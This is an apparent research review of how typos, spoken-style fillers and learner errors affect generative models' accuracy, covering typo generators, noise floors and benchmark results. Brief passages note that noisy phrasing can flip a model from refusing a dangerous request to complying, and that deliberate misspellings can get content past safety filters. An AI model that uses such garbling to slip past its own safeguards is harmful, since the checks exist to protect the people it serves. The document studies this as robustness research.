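# How typos and spoken-style errors affect the robustness and security of generative models

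## What natural noise is, and how a model reads it

A generative model produces text, code, images or speech in response to a request. People who send these requests hit the wrong key or hesitate while dictating, and many make mistakes because they are writing in a second language. Tests of models mostly use carefully edited questions. To study robustness to natural noise, researchers add ordinary human errors to a clean request and see how the model's behaviour changes. The errors could lead to wrong answers, and they could also affect safety, since a model that declines a dangerous request in tidy English might respond differently to the same request with three typos.

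A school arithmetic question illustrates these errors: if a man uses two pads of thirty sheets every week, how many sheets does he use in a month? In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) put this question through programs that imitate typing and speech. The clean, mistyped and dictated wordings below come from that paper, but the learner's wording is invented.

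| Version | How the question opens | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Miguel uses 2 pads of paper a week | Nothing |
| Mistyped | Miguel uses 2 pads of paoer a week | One letter, from a neighbouring key |
| Dictated | um, so, like, if Miguel, uh, uses two pads of paper, you know, every week | Fillers, a numeral turned into a word, and no full stop before the next fact |
| Learner of English | Miguel is using 2 pad of paper in the week | Verb form, plural and preposition |

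A human reader would reach the same answer from all four versions, but the errors affect different parts of the text. The typo misspells one word and leaves the grammar intact. The dictated version has no misspelt words, but it runs two facts and a question together. A spell checker would find no misspelt words in the learner's sentence either.

### Definitions

Natural noise means the errors and irregularities that people produce when typing, speaking or writing a second language, without meaning to mislead the model. Hu and colleagues call such input "systematic and benign". It is systematic because slips have causes. Typing errors, for example, follow the keyboard layout, which differs between languages, as *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) stresses. Natural noise includes both what linguists call errors, which come from not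 knowing the rule, and what they call mistakes, which come from fatigue or carelessness. Sperduti and Moreo (2025) review this distinction in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*.

Synthetic noise comes from a program that inserts errors, whether or not they resemble human ones. The mistyped and dictated versions of Miguel's question are therefore synthetic, since a rule swapped the letter and a language model wrote the hesitations. An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone chooses because it makes the model fail. An attacker can try hundreds of variants and keep the one that works, while a typist doesn't select errors for their effect. A paraphrase replaces correct wording with other correct wording. The distinction between natural noise and paraphrase is less clear with some dictation tools, which use a language model to rewrite the speaker's words as fluent text before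 passing them on.

All of these definitions depend on where a change came from and why someone made it. The string alone doesn't show either, because "paoer" could be a typist's mistake, the output of a random-number generator or an attacker's edit.

### Hard cases

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) used "natural" noise to mean real people's misspellings inserted into different sentences. They collected misspellings from Wikipedia edit histories and from the writing of people learning German and Czech. They then took a set of texts and replaced every word for which they had a recorded error, up to half of all words. The translation systems of the day performed much worse on the altered texts. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation, the system that handled German best fell from 34.8 to 14.0.

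In *NoiseQA*, Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021) classed human misspellings pasted into other text as synthetic rather than natural, because the errors no longer appear in the context where a person made them. To collect natural typing errors, they asked three people to retype questions while seeing the original but not what they were typing, so that they couldn't correct mistakes. Of the retyped questions, 51.6% differed from the original by at least one character. To collect natural speech errors, they recorded people reading the questions aloud and transcribed the recordings with a speech recogniser.

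Results differed greatly depending on whether the noise was synthetic or natural. The language model BERT scored 84.7 on clean questions, on a measure of how much its answers overlapped with the correct ones. Programmed typing errors lowered the score to 73.6, while real retyping lowered it only to 81.8. Human speech, however, lowered the score more than synthetic speech did, to 67.1 on transcripts of human speakers compared with 77.0 on transcripts of a synthetic voice. Much of the difference comes from how many errors each source introduced. Word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the original, was 24% for the programmed typos and 7% for the retyped questions. It was 17% for the synthetic voice and 31% for the human speakers.

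Sperduti and Moreo call pasted human errors "hybrid". The stricter label is better here, since a program decides where the errors go and how many there are, and no person misspells half of their words. Belinkov and Bisk's data show why the difference matters. None of their systems trained only on synthetic noise handled the human errors well. They read about 40 of the German errors and found that a third reflected how words sound and another third were missing letters. Their programs produced neither kind. A later reply, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), reported a more encouraging result. Training on a mixture of synthetic errors recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the quality lost to human ones. Synthetic noise is therefore a partial substitute for human errors. The scores in all three works are historical, because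 the systems behind them predate today's chat models.

A typo that forms another valid word can change what a sentence means. "Miguel uses 2 pads of paper a weak" is still natural noise if a person or a recogniser produced it by accident, and the rest of the sentence makes the intended word plain. But "Should I now take the tablets?", from someone who meant "not", is a sensible request for something else, and a model that answers it as written has done nothing wrong. Experimenters therefore have to check that the noisy version still asks the same question. Hu and colleagues protected all numbers from typing errors and had a language model judge whether each spoken-style rewrite kept its meaning; it passed 89% of the conversational ones. This check was rough. The judge was the same small model that had written the rewrites, and when the researchers read 20 failures on approved items by hand,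 they found that three of the rewrites had changed the meaning.

The last difficulty is that deliberate misspellings can look accidental. Some writers stretch a word ("woooow") for emphasis, and others misspell one to get spam or abuse past a filter. Stretching counts as natural noise because the writer is not trying to mislead the model. Misspelling to defeat a filter is an adversarial perturbation, even if thousands of people type the same string by accident. Human readers can guess at intent, and annotators in *Misspelling Semantics In Thai* (2022) sorted misspelt words into intentional and unintentional ones. The definition depends on intent, so it works in an experiment, where the researcher knows how each error arose, but is of little use to a deployed filter that receives only the string.

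### From keystrokes and sound to tokens

A language model works on numbers. Software called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list that developers build from a large body of text. A common word such as "paper" is usually one token. "Paoer" probably isn't on the list, so the tokeniser splits it into shorter fragments, and the model receives the numbers for those fragments instead of the ones it learned for "paper". The model can still recover the word from its surroundings, and the number of original tokens that remain matters a great deal.

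Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, measured how much typos fragment words. Neighbouring-key errors in English text raised the token count from 1.24 to 2.23 per word with the tokeniser of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of 2023. Even deleting letters made the token sequence longer. Yet newer models coped far better than older ones. Peters and Martins estimated that, if every word had two adjacent letters swapped, a small older system translating English to French would lose 71 points on a learned quality score, a 7-billion-parameter language model 19, and GPT-3.5 about 4. None of the open models had special training against noise. Size alone does not explain the gain either, since two multilingual systems of roughly equal size (1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters) behaved quite differently.

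OpenAI's *Voice agents* guide for developers describes two ways for a model to receive speech. In a chained pipeline, a recogniser transcribes the speech, a text model answers the transcript and a third component speaks the answer. Other models take the audio directly. The transcript omits tone and emphasis and may contain misheard words, so one might expect direct audio to be safer.

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) tested that expectation by comparing each of three open audio models with a recogniser chained to the same language model. Both kinds of system can mishear a word. In one question, a "mountie" at a subway station became "Amante", which removed the clue to Canada, and both the chained system and its audio counterpart answered New York City instead of Toronto. Billa found that two of the audio models formed the literal words of the transcript internally and depended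 on them to do the task. Background chatter as loud as the speaker lowered the chained system's accuracy by 0.5 to 4.2 points, while the audio models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on sentiment and commonsense questions. The open models had at most about 8 billion parameters and the only commercial one was Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the gap may well be different for current systems.

### Refusals and filters

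After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on example requests paired with the responses the developer wants. For dangerous requests, the wanted response is a refusal. This training makes the model tend to refuse requests that resemble those examples, but it doesn't store a list of forbidden phrases or specify how close the resemblance has to be. If the examples are mostly spelled correctly, only testing can show whether a garbled request falls outside the learned pattern or the model recovers the meaning and refuses as usual.

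A safety filter is separate from the main model and can block a request before that model produces anything. It can be a list of banned words or a guard model, which labels requests or responses safe or unsafe. OpenAI notes that in a chained voice pipeline, a developer can run policy checks on the transcript before the text model responds. The filter and the text model both use the speech recogniser's transcript, so a misheard word affects both. They can also fail separately. The model may still refuse a misspelt request that gets past the filter, and a typo that turns an innocent word into an alarming one may get a harmless user blocked.

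### How researchers measure robustness

The basic method is a paired comparison, in which researchers give a model clean and noisy versions of many items and score both. The change in accuracy is the number of items the model gets right only in the noisy version, minus the number it gets right only in the clean version, divided by the total number of items. Pairing keeps the difficulty of the questions constant, so an easier set of noisy questions cannot hide the harm.

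Average accuracy can hide how many answers change. If typos break 8 answers in 100 and fix 6 others, accuracy drops by only 2 points, although 14 answers have changed, or "flipped". For refusals, the direction of the flip also matters. A change from refusal to compliance is a safeguard failure, while the reverse change turns away someone with a legitimate request.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, saw this kind of reshuffling after changes much milder than typos, such as tidying spaces or putting a neutral label around the request. On 150 tasks that required calling a software tool, average accuracy stayed within about two points for each of three models, but the set of tasks each model passed changed. Their headline claim, that rewording produces 11 to 58 times the variation of a plain rerun, needs caution because it appears to compare the spread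 across single tasks with the spread across whole-run averages, which is naturally much smaller.

Answers can flip even without noise. When Hu and colleagues scored the same clean items twice, 7.5% of the answers changed. Random sampling was not the cause, because they had set the models always to pick the most probable next token. Computers round when they add decimal numbers, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with how a server groups prompts into batches. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how an identical prompt can yield different tokens depending on how many others share its batch. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, the rounding decides which one the model picks, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards.

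The noise floor is the share of results that change on an identical rerun. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), reruns of arithmetic questions on small open models changed between 1.2% and 2.3% of outcomes. Chen and colleagues found that between 0.7% and 2.7% of their tasks ever changed result over ten reruns. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), between 1.0% and 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed. The noise floor varies with the set-up, so each study needs to measure its own. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) suggests running fixed inputs several times to estimate the system's variability, and it treats sensitivity to injected errors as a separate test.

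A claim that typos flipped 5% of a model's refusals is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many flip when the same prompts are rerun without typos. This floor affects averages less, because rerun flips go about equally in both directions and mostly cancel. So if nearly all the flips under noise go from refusal to compliance, chance is a poor explanation, even when the total is not far above the floor.

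## How researchers make noise that resembles real mistakes

### How often people make mistakes

How much noise a test should contain depends on how often people make mistakes, and the available figures count different things. The WaLLM paper reports spelling errors in 9% of free-form queries to a WhatsApp chatbot. The share of misspelt words must be much lower. If every query had ten words and errors were spread randomly across words, 9% of queries would correspond to about one misspelt word in a hundred.

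A far higher figure appears in Zenity Labs' *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, a post about monitoring software, which puts the share of real inputs with typos, dropped punctuation or odd capitals at more than 40%. The post summarises *Latent Undertow*, a paper by the company's researchers David, Fomin and LeVi (2026). They apply the figure to typing errors and "grammatical noise", and credit it to *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024). Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 examine only 500 user inputs from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and it found a typo, a grammar mistake or unrelated content in over 40% of them. Because a perfectly spelled question with an unrelated paragraph attached would count, the figure is at best an upper limit on typos and grammar mistakes together, and it can't be used as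 a typo rate.

Two large studies measured typing directly by asking volunteers to copy sentences. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, studied 168,000 people using computer keyboards and found that about 1.2% of characters in the finished text were wrong. Palin, Feit and colleagues (2019), in *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, found a rate of 2.3% among 37,000 people typing on phones. Both rates count only the errors left after people fixed the ones they noticed, which are the errors that would reach a model.

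Robustness benchmarks count errors by word instead of by character. If wrong characters occurred independently, a five-letter word would contain at least one about 6% of the time on a computer and 11% on a phone. The true shares are probably lower because errors cluster. For example, a skipped word counts as several wrong characters.

The usual benchmark typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70% look high against these numbers. A rate of 10% is near the top of what the typing studies imply, and the other two are far beyond it. Benchmarks also spread errors more evenly. At 10%, every sixty-word arithmetic problem gets six typos, whereas in real traffic many messages would have none and a few would have many. Heavy noise is useful for finding the point at which a model breaks down, but a score at 70% doesn't estimate the performance users experience. David and colleagues call typos in every second word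 a stress test, and they don't claim that their milder mix, about three edited characters per message, matches any measured group of users.

### MulTypo, step by step

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* introduced MulTypo, a typo generator that handles twelve languages, from English and Russian to Tamil. It takes each language's keyboard layout from a public database. The user supplies a text and a ratio of typos to words. The paper demonstrates a ratio of 0.4 with the sentence "Colorless green ideas smell furiously".

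1. **Count the typos.** The program multiplies the number of words by the ratio and rounds the result. Five words times 0.4 gives two typos. Rounding matters for short texts, since a four-word sentence at a ratio of 0.1 gets none.

2. **Draw a word.** Longer words attract more typos, but not in full proportion to their length, so the program weights each word by the square root of its number of letters. "Colorless" and "furiously" have nine letters and a weight of 3. The three five-letter words have a weight of about 2.24. The weights add up to about 12.7, so each nine-letter word has a probability of 0.24 and each five-letter word 0.18.

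3. **Draw a position.** The first letter has a weight of 0 and never changes, because errors at the start of a word are rare. The second letter has a weight of 0.1 and the last 0.2, and the weights rise in equal steps between them. In "furiously", this gives the second letter a chance of about 8% and the final "y" about 17%.

4. **Draw an edit.** Replacement, deletion and transposition each have a probability of 28.25%. Insertion has 15.25%, because an earlier study of keystroke logs found it less common.

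5. **Check the result and repeat.** If the edit leaves the word unchanged or undoes an earlier one, the program tries another. After a successful edit it halves the word's weight and returns to step 2.

Step 4 picks replacement and inserted letters from the keys immediately to the left and right of the intended one, because sideways slips are more common than slips to the row above or below. A replacement can turn "ideas" into "ideaa", and an insertion after the intended letter can turn "green" into "greenm". A deletion drops a letter, so "Colorless" can become "Coorless".

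Two letters can be transposed only if a touch typist would type them with different hands, because this error comes from the hands falling out of step. For example, "furiously" can become "furioulsy" because the left hand types "s" and the right hand types "l", but it can't become "furiuosly" because the right hand types both "o" and "u". The space after a word can also be transposed, as in one of the paper's German examples, where "der Teile" becomes "de rTeile".

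Suppose the first draw picks "furiously". Its weight drops from 3 to 1.5, and its chance of being drawn again falls from 24% to 13%. A typical result is "Colorless greenm ideas smell furioulsy". Both typos still land in the same word about one time in nine, so a ratio of 0.4 doesn't guarantee that 40% of the words contain an error.

MulTypo never edits numbers, written as digits or as words, because changing a quantity would change the correct answer. The rule covers any word that contains a listed number word, so taken literally it also protects "phone" and "money", which contain "one", and "often", which contains "ten". This makes the noise slightly less realistic, a tradeoff the paper accepts for numbers in general.

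The program models slips of the finger on a physical keyboard. It has no rule for misspellings by people who don't know how to spell a word like "necessary", and it leaves out touchscreens and autocorrect, which can replace a slip with a different correctly spelled word. It also can't handle Chinese, where people usually type the sound of a word and then choose the characters from a menu.

### Collecting errors and learning them

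Researchers can collect real mistakes from Wikipedia's edit history without deciding in advance what those mistakes look like. When an editor changes "recieve" to "receive", the history keeps both the error and its correction. A program can gather such pairs and insert the misspellings into other text, as Belinkov and Bisk did to test older translation systems. WikiTypo, from *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* by Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), applies this method to several languages.

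The result still counts as synthetic noise because a program places the misspellings. The collection contains only errors that survived until someone saved the page, and it has nothing for words with no recorded misspelling. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* notes that some pairs in WikiTypo aren't spelling corrections, because the editor replaced a word with one of a different meaning. Inserting these replacements into a test question can change its meaning.

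Grammar mistakes are harder to produce by swapping single words, because whether an article is missing or a tense is wrong depends on the rest of the sentence. Wang and colleagues therefore trained language models to make the mistakes. They took large collections of faulty sentences paired with corrections, which developers use to build grammar checkers, and reversed the pairs so that a model received the correct sentence and learned to produce the faulty one. They trained four such models, each for a different range of word error rates, and applied them to 1,000 exam questions.

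How well the generators imitate second-language writers depends on the two collections they learned from. JFLEG consists of sentences by learners of English. C4-200M is much larger, but a model produced its errors, so the generators partly learned to imitate a model's mistakes. Learners with different first languages also make different errors, and a model trained on a mixture will blend them.

The same team built generators for misheard speech. They ran more than 1,000 hours of recordings through Whisper-Tiny, a small speech recogniser from OpenAI, and compared the output with the correct transcripts. They sorted the pairs into four bands by word error rate, from under 10% to 30–40%, with 80,000 pairs in each. A separate 1.1-billion-parameter model then learned to turn clean text into text with the errors of each band. Researchers can therefore add plausible mishearings to a written benchmark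 without recording anyone reading it. The training recordings were mostly of people reading prepared text, so the generators learned which words a small recogniser confuses but had little chance to learn how people hesitate.

### The HIVE suite

Hu and colleagues built the Human Input-Variation Engine (HIVE), which produced the versions of Miguel's paper question in the previous section. MulTypo mixes several errors in one text, but HIVE applies only one kind of change at a time, so a drop in accuracy can be traced to that change. It has six keyboard operators and eleven voice operators, each a rule or model that makes one kind of change. Two further changes, moving the question before the facts and reordering the answer options, serve as controls.

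| Keyboard operator | Slip it imitates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring key | The finger lands one key off | paper → paoer |
| Swapped letters | Two fingers strike in the wrong order | sheets → sehets |
| Repeated letter | The finger stays on the key too long | paper → papper |
| Extra key | The finger touches two keys at once | pad → pasd |
| Missed space | The thumb barely touches the space bar | a week → aweek |
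| Arbitrary letter | None (a comparison) | paper → pazer |

The experimenter sets how many words to edit and how many edits to make to each. The choice of words depends on a fixed seed for each question, so every model gets the same typos. HIVE has no operator for dropping a letter, although that is one of MulTypo's three most frequent edits.

For spoken-style noise, two operators rewrite a question as someone might say it, either in casual conversation or in a prepared talk. Both use Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Hu and colleagues prompt it to write a word-for-word transcript of speech, with fillers, brief hesitations and some false starts. They give it two worked examples and instruct it not to answer the question or change any number or fact. They aim for fillers to make up about 5% of words in the conversational version and 1.5% in the prepared one. These rates come from recordings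 of podcasts and talks where available, and otherwise from earlier literature.

The model used filler words at more than twice the rate specified in its instructions. Its conversational versions contained about eight fillers each, roughly 12% of the text, and averaged 69 words, compared with 41 in the originals. They also chained clauses with commas, using 18 commas per question compared with about two in the written version.

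Three more operators imitate dictation tools that clean up what the user said. One compresses the spoken version into a short textbook question, and the other two tighten the wording but keep the order of the facts. Another operator only deletes the fillers from the spoken version. The remaining five each make a single change to the written question: adding fillers, spelling out numbers, dropping small words such as articles, removing capitals and punctuation, or swapping in words that sound alike. Researchers can then separate the effect of fillers from that of sentence structure by comparing, for example, a written question with added fillers and a spoken one without any.

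Hu and colleagues built a version of HIVE that passed the text through a synthetic voice and a speech recogniser, but they left it out of the reported runs because a synthetic voice speaks too clearly to cause many errors. Ravichander and colleagues' results support this concern. Because the reported runs use no audio, HIVE's spoken questions contain hesitations and rambling sentences but almost no misheard words, whereas Wang and colleagues' generators produce mainly misheard words.

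Asking a language model to write like a hesitant person may also not be enough to make it do so. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, studied models that simulate chatbot users. Earlier research had found that such models write turns that are too cooperative and too well structured. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant against a role-playing model and another against a model trained on real people's messages, then had 283 people compare the results. The assistant trained against the role-playing model did no better than the untrained one, winning 51% of comparisons, while the other won 58%. Giving the role-playing models personalities, such as an impatient user, improved the resulting assistants in automated tests, but they still did worse than the assistant trained against the model of real people's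 messages.

The study was of typed conversations, so it is only indirect evidence about how models imitate speech. HIVE's excess fillers show that a model can exaggerate the flaws of real speech as well as remove them. The remedy for either error would be to check or train the model against recordings of real people.

### Testing whether the noise is realistic

A direct test is to ask people whether the errors look natural. MulTypo took 30 sentences per language and added typos to half with its own method and to the other half with a simple baseline, which made the same four kinds of edit but ignored the keyboard layout. Each half had five sentences at each of three typo rates (10%, 40% and 70%). At least 15 people per language marked every sentence as natural or unnatural.

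English readers accepted on average 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences and 4.8 of the 15 baseline ones. MulTypo did significantly better in every one of the twelve languages except Arabic. Arabic readers slightly preferred the baseline, 6.6 to 6.0, but that difference could easily be chance. MulTypo's advantage in Tamil was small, 6.1 to 5.1. In every language, ratings fell as the typo rate rose, which fits the evidence that people rarely make errors that often.

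The result favors MulTypo over random editing, which is an easy baseline to beat. None of the test sentences contained typos that people had actually made, so the test can't show whether readers could tell MulTypo's errors from real ones. More than half of the readers judging Armenian, Bengali and Georgian also said they weren't fluent in the language, while all the English readers were native or nearly so. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave similar verdicts when the researchers asked it the same question ten times per sentence. In English, it judged 13.5 sentences natural for MulTypo and 7.2 for random editing. But ten answers from one model are a weak substitute for ten readers, because they all reflect that model's habits.

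Even when each simulated error looks natural, the errors may occur at unrealistic rates. Realistic noise would match how many messages contain errors, how many errors those messages contain and how often each kind occurs. MulTypo bases its mix of edits on keystroke research but lets the user set the number of typos. HIVE tests each kind of slip in a separate condition, so averaging across its keyboard conditions would treat doubled letters and neighbouring-key errors as equally common. Wang and colleagues built their typos in equal parts from lists of common misspellings, neighbouring-key errors and random letters, and the random third doesn't resemble human mistakes.

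Even with numbers protected, a typo can turn one real word into another and change the question. If MulTypo deletes the "m" in "smell", the demonstration sentence becomes "Colorless green ideas sell furiously", which contains no visible error. The chance of this on any one draw is below 1%. But MulTypo checks for reversed edits and has no dictionary to detect when a typo forms another word, so some questions in a set of thousands will change meaning.

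Rewriting by a language model carries a larger risk of changing a question's meaning. The model that checked whether HIVE's rewrites preserved meaning accepted 94% of the prepared-talk versions but only 73% of the compressed ones. Excluding the rejected items reduced the measured loss due to compression from 24% to 15% of clean accuracy, so a large part of the apparent fragility came from questions that had changed. The true share of changed questions could be higher, because the model was judging its own rewrites.

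David and colleagues tested whether typos preserved a prompt's meaning by comparing model replies to clean and mistyped versions. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged 594 pairs of replies from three models and found that both replies showed the same interpretation of the request in 94.6% of them. Using a separate judge guards against a model approving its own writing, but in the remaining 5.4%, either the typo could have changed the request or the model could have misinterpreted it.

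### Whether realism changes the results

MulTypo and HIVE both found that arbitrary typos do more damage than realistic ones, though they report considerably different gaps. This difference gives researchers a reason to imitate real mistakes instead of using random letters.

With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, arbitrary typos did significantly more damage than MulTypo's on reading comprehension and arithmetic at every typo rate. On exam questions and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, the differences could have been chance. In translation the gap was significant only at 70%. The researchers then added WikiTypo to the comparison and tested another small model, Gemma 3 4B, in English, German, French and Hindi. These are its scores at a typo rate of 40%, where higher is better:

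| Task | Arbitrary typos | WikiTypo | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences | 48.8 | 50.2 | 49.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 63.2 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Exam questions | 33.2 | 33.9 | 37.5 |
| School arithmetic | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| Translation | 30.2 | 28.1 | 31.4 |

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* describes MulTypo's effect as generally falling between those of the other two methods and treats this as evidence of realism. The paper's scores don't fit that description well. MulTypo was usually the least harmful of the three, with the model scoring highest under it in 12 of 15 comparisons across five tasks and three typo rates. WikiTypo, the only method that uses real people's misspellings, was more harmful than arbitrary typos in 7 of the 15. Its word substitutions may explain some of that, but the results still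 can't support a general rule that human errors are less harmful.

The gap in arithmetic scores also looks too large for keyboard constraints to explain. At a typo rate of 70%, the model scored 38.8 with MulTypo and 12.0 with the baseline's arbitrary typos. The paper describes the baseline as ignoring keyboard constraints but doesn't make clear whether it spares numbers and first letters, as MulTypo does. If the baseline changes numbers, many of the arithmetic problems would have had different quantities, and no model could have recovered the original answers.

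HIVE provides a cleaner comparison. Its neighbouring-key and arbitrary-letter operators replace letters at the same density and with the same protection for numbers, so they differ only in which letter they insert. Across five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, neighbouring keys lowered accuracy by 3.07 percentage points and arbitrary letters by 3.61. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05), but the test treated 25 combinations of model and random seed as separate observations, and five runs of the same model are not fully independent. On one of the three arithmetic sets, neighbouring keys lowered accuracy slightly more than arbitrary letters.

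The two teams also explain the advantage differently, though neither tested its explanation. MulTypo suggests that the models' training text contained similar typos. Hu and colleagues point to the keyboard layout, which places letters that often occur together far apart, so hitting a neighbouring key rarely produces another plausible fragment.

In HIVE, the type of typo affected accuracy more than the choice of wrong letter. Models lost 5.9% of their clean accuracy when letters were replaced with arbitrary ones and 5.0% when they were replaced with neighbouring keys, but only 2.8% when letters were swapped and 1.4% when they were doubled. A benchmark that only replaces letters will therefore make typing errors look more harmful than one that also includes swapped and doubled letters in realistic proportions, even if it only uses neighbouring keys.

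## How typing errors change answers, code and images

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* includes an arithmetic problem about a 1,000-piece jigsaw puzzle. Poppy places a quarter of the pieces, her mother places a third of the rest, and the model has to work out how many remain. OLMo-2 7B, a small open model, correctly answered 500. When the question contained typos such as "isa solving" and "piecrs", the model gave a wrong number, although every quantity was intact. It also failed on mistyped German and Russian versions.

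MulTypo and HIVE each ran a typo generator on large sets of questions, which gives a more reliable estimate of how often a typo spoils an answer than a single example could. Both found that typing errors lower accuracy, but they seem to disagree about how many errors a model can tolerate before accuracy drops.

### Which tasks suffer

The MulTypo team tested 18 open models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. They used three sizes from each of three families (Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2), with a base and an instruction-tuned version of each size. Base models have only learned to continue text, while instruction-tuned models have been trained further to follow requests. The team added typos to the test material but not to the task instructions.

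Averaged over languages, the instruction-tuned Qwen models scored just over 50 on reading comprehension with clean text and about 45 at a typo rate of 10%. Their arithmetic score fell from about 40 to 27 at a typo rate of 70%. Their scores on inference between sentences hardly changed at 10%, and the OLMo models lost fewer than 10 points on that task even at 70%. The team concluded that typos do the most harm when a model has to reason and write out an answer.

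Guessing complicates this conclusion. A model that understands nothing still gets a third of the inference items right, because there are only three possible labels, whereas guessing at an arithmetic answer earns almost nothing. Scores on inference and multiple choice therefore have less room to fall. The effect shows up in Gemma 3 4B's scores with MulTypo's errors at all three typo rates:

| Task | 10% typos | 40% typos | 70% typos | Expected from guessing |
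|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 33 |
| Reading comprehension | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 | 25 |
| Exam questions | 43.4 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 25 |
| School arithmetic | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 | About 0 |
| Translation | 35.4 | 31.4 | 29.7 | Not applicable |

A small drop on a multiple-choice test doesn't mean the model understood the garbled text, because guessing alone earns some points. Between typo rates of 10% and 70%, arithmetic lost 28% of its score and inference lost 23%, which makes arithmetic look slightly more fragile. If only the part of the score above guessing counts, inference lost 56% and exam questions lost 66%, while arithmetic still lost 28%. These results come from one small model under unrealistically heavy noise.

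The arithmetic results may partly reflect a limit on answer length. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* limited each worked solution to 200 tokens, so a model that used some of them interpreting misspelt words could run out before stating its answer and be scored as failing to solve the problem. The paper also tested three Qwen3 models on harder problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy generally fell as typos increased, but with 60 problems per language, each problem is worth 1.7 percentage points, so the results can't show whether typos affect harder problems more.

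Hu and colleagues ran HIVE on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B and Phi-4. They drew 200 questions from each of five benchmarks and used all 164 programming problems in a sixth. As a share of accuracy on clean prompts, the loss ranged from 0.9% for a missed space to 5.9% for arbitrary letters. An extra key caused a 2.1% loss. Excluding items whose meaning had changed, as judged by a model, altered these figures by at most 0.6 points.

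The table shows the losses by benchmark. The last column is the unweighted average for the five types of error that imitate human typing, so it excludes errors that use arbitrary letters.

| Benchmark | Task | Clean accuracy | Points lost to neighbouring keys | Points lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 71.8% | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| GSM-Symbolic | The same problems with new names and numbers | 67.9% | 4.1 | 1.2 |
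| GSM1k | Newly written problems in the same style | 65.1% | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 69.9% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Science questions, multiple choice | 32.6% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions, multiple choice | 58.6% | 4.1 | 2.5 |

In these results, the largest average loss is on TruthfulQA, which is multiple choice, and code lost no more than the science questions. The losses therefore don't divide neatly between written and multiple-choice answers. Hu and colleagues report larger average losses on GSM8K (4.3 points) and HumanEval (5.3) than on MMLU-Pro (1.1), but those averages cover all of HIVE's changes, and the spoken-style rewrites account for most of the difference.

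The losses on GSM1k were smaller, which also suggests that some of the damage on GSM8K may have come from altering problems the models had memorised. Hu and colleagues tested this mainly on the spoken versions, where about 79% of the loss remained on the new problems. The evidence for typing errors is mixed, because GSM-Symbolic also changed the wording, yet neighbouring-key errors did nearly as much damage there as on GSM8K.

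Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, give further evidence that multiple-choice questions are not safe from typos. They added typos to 10%, 30% and 50% of the words in questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks and tested 12 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, accuracy fell steadily as typos increased, and the worst-affected model, Phi-3.5-mini, lost 10.6%. Doubling or removing letters also lowered MMLU scores. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they found no clear trend. They suggest that the difficulty of the questions outweighed the effect of the typos. Another possible explanation is that these small models were already guessing many of the answers, so typos could not lower their scores much.

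There is still good reason to expect more trouble with arithmetic, because a solution takes several steps and one misread fact at the start makes everything after it wrong. In multiple choice, clean answer options can help the model work out what a garbled question meant. HIVE and LANTERN kept the options clean in their typo tests. MulTypo's prompt templates allowed typos in the answer options and the reading passage as well as the question, which may be why reading comprehension scores fell so much at a typo rate of only 10%.

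### Typos in requests for code

HIVE's programming test put typos only into the written description of what a function should do, leaving the function's name, inputs and examples of correct results intact. The models may have worked out the task from the examples, as a person who misread the description often could. Neighbouring-key typos lowered the share of working programs by 1.5 percentage points, or two to three of the 164 problems, but results varied by about 4 points between models and runs. Missed spaces had no measurable effect.

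*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) used the same restriction for its typo tests, because an error in the code itself could break the program for reasons unrelated to how the model reads the request. This leaves out a common situation, since programmers also mistype the names of variables, files and commands. A model that copies "cutsomer_id" from the request will write a program that fails, even if it interpreted the intention correctly. The small losses on HumanEval don't measure the effect of such errors.

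### Whether one typo in ten words matters

Hu and colleagues also varied the amount of noise, using two of their models and three benchmarks. They put errors in 6% to 100% of words, with one to three edits in each of those words. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of words contained an error, then fell. On GSM8K, it dropped by 30 to 40 points when every word contained an error.

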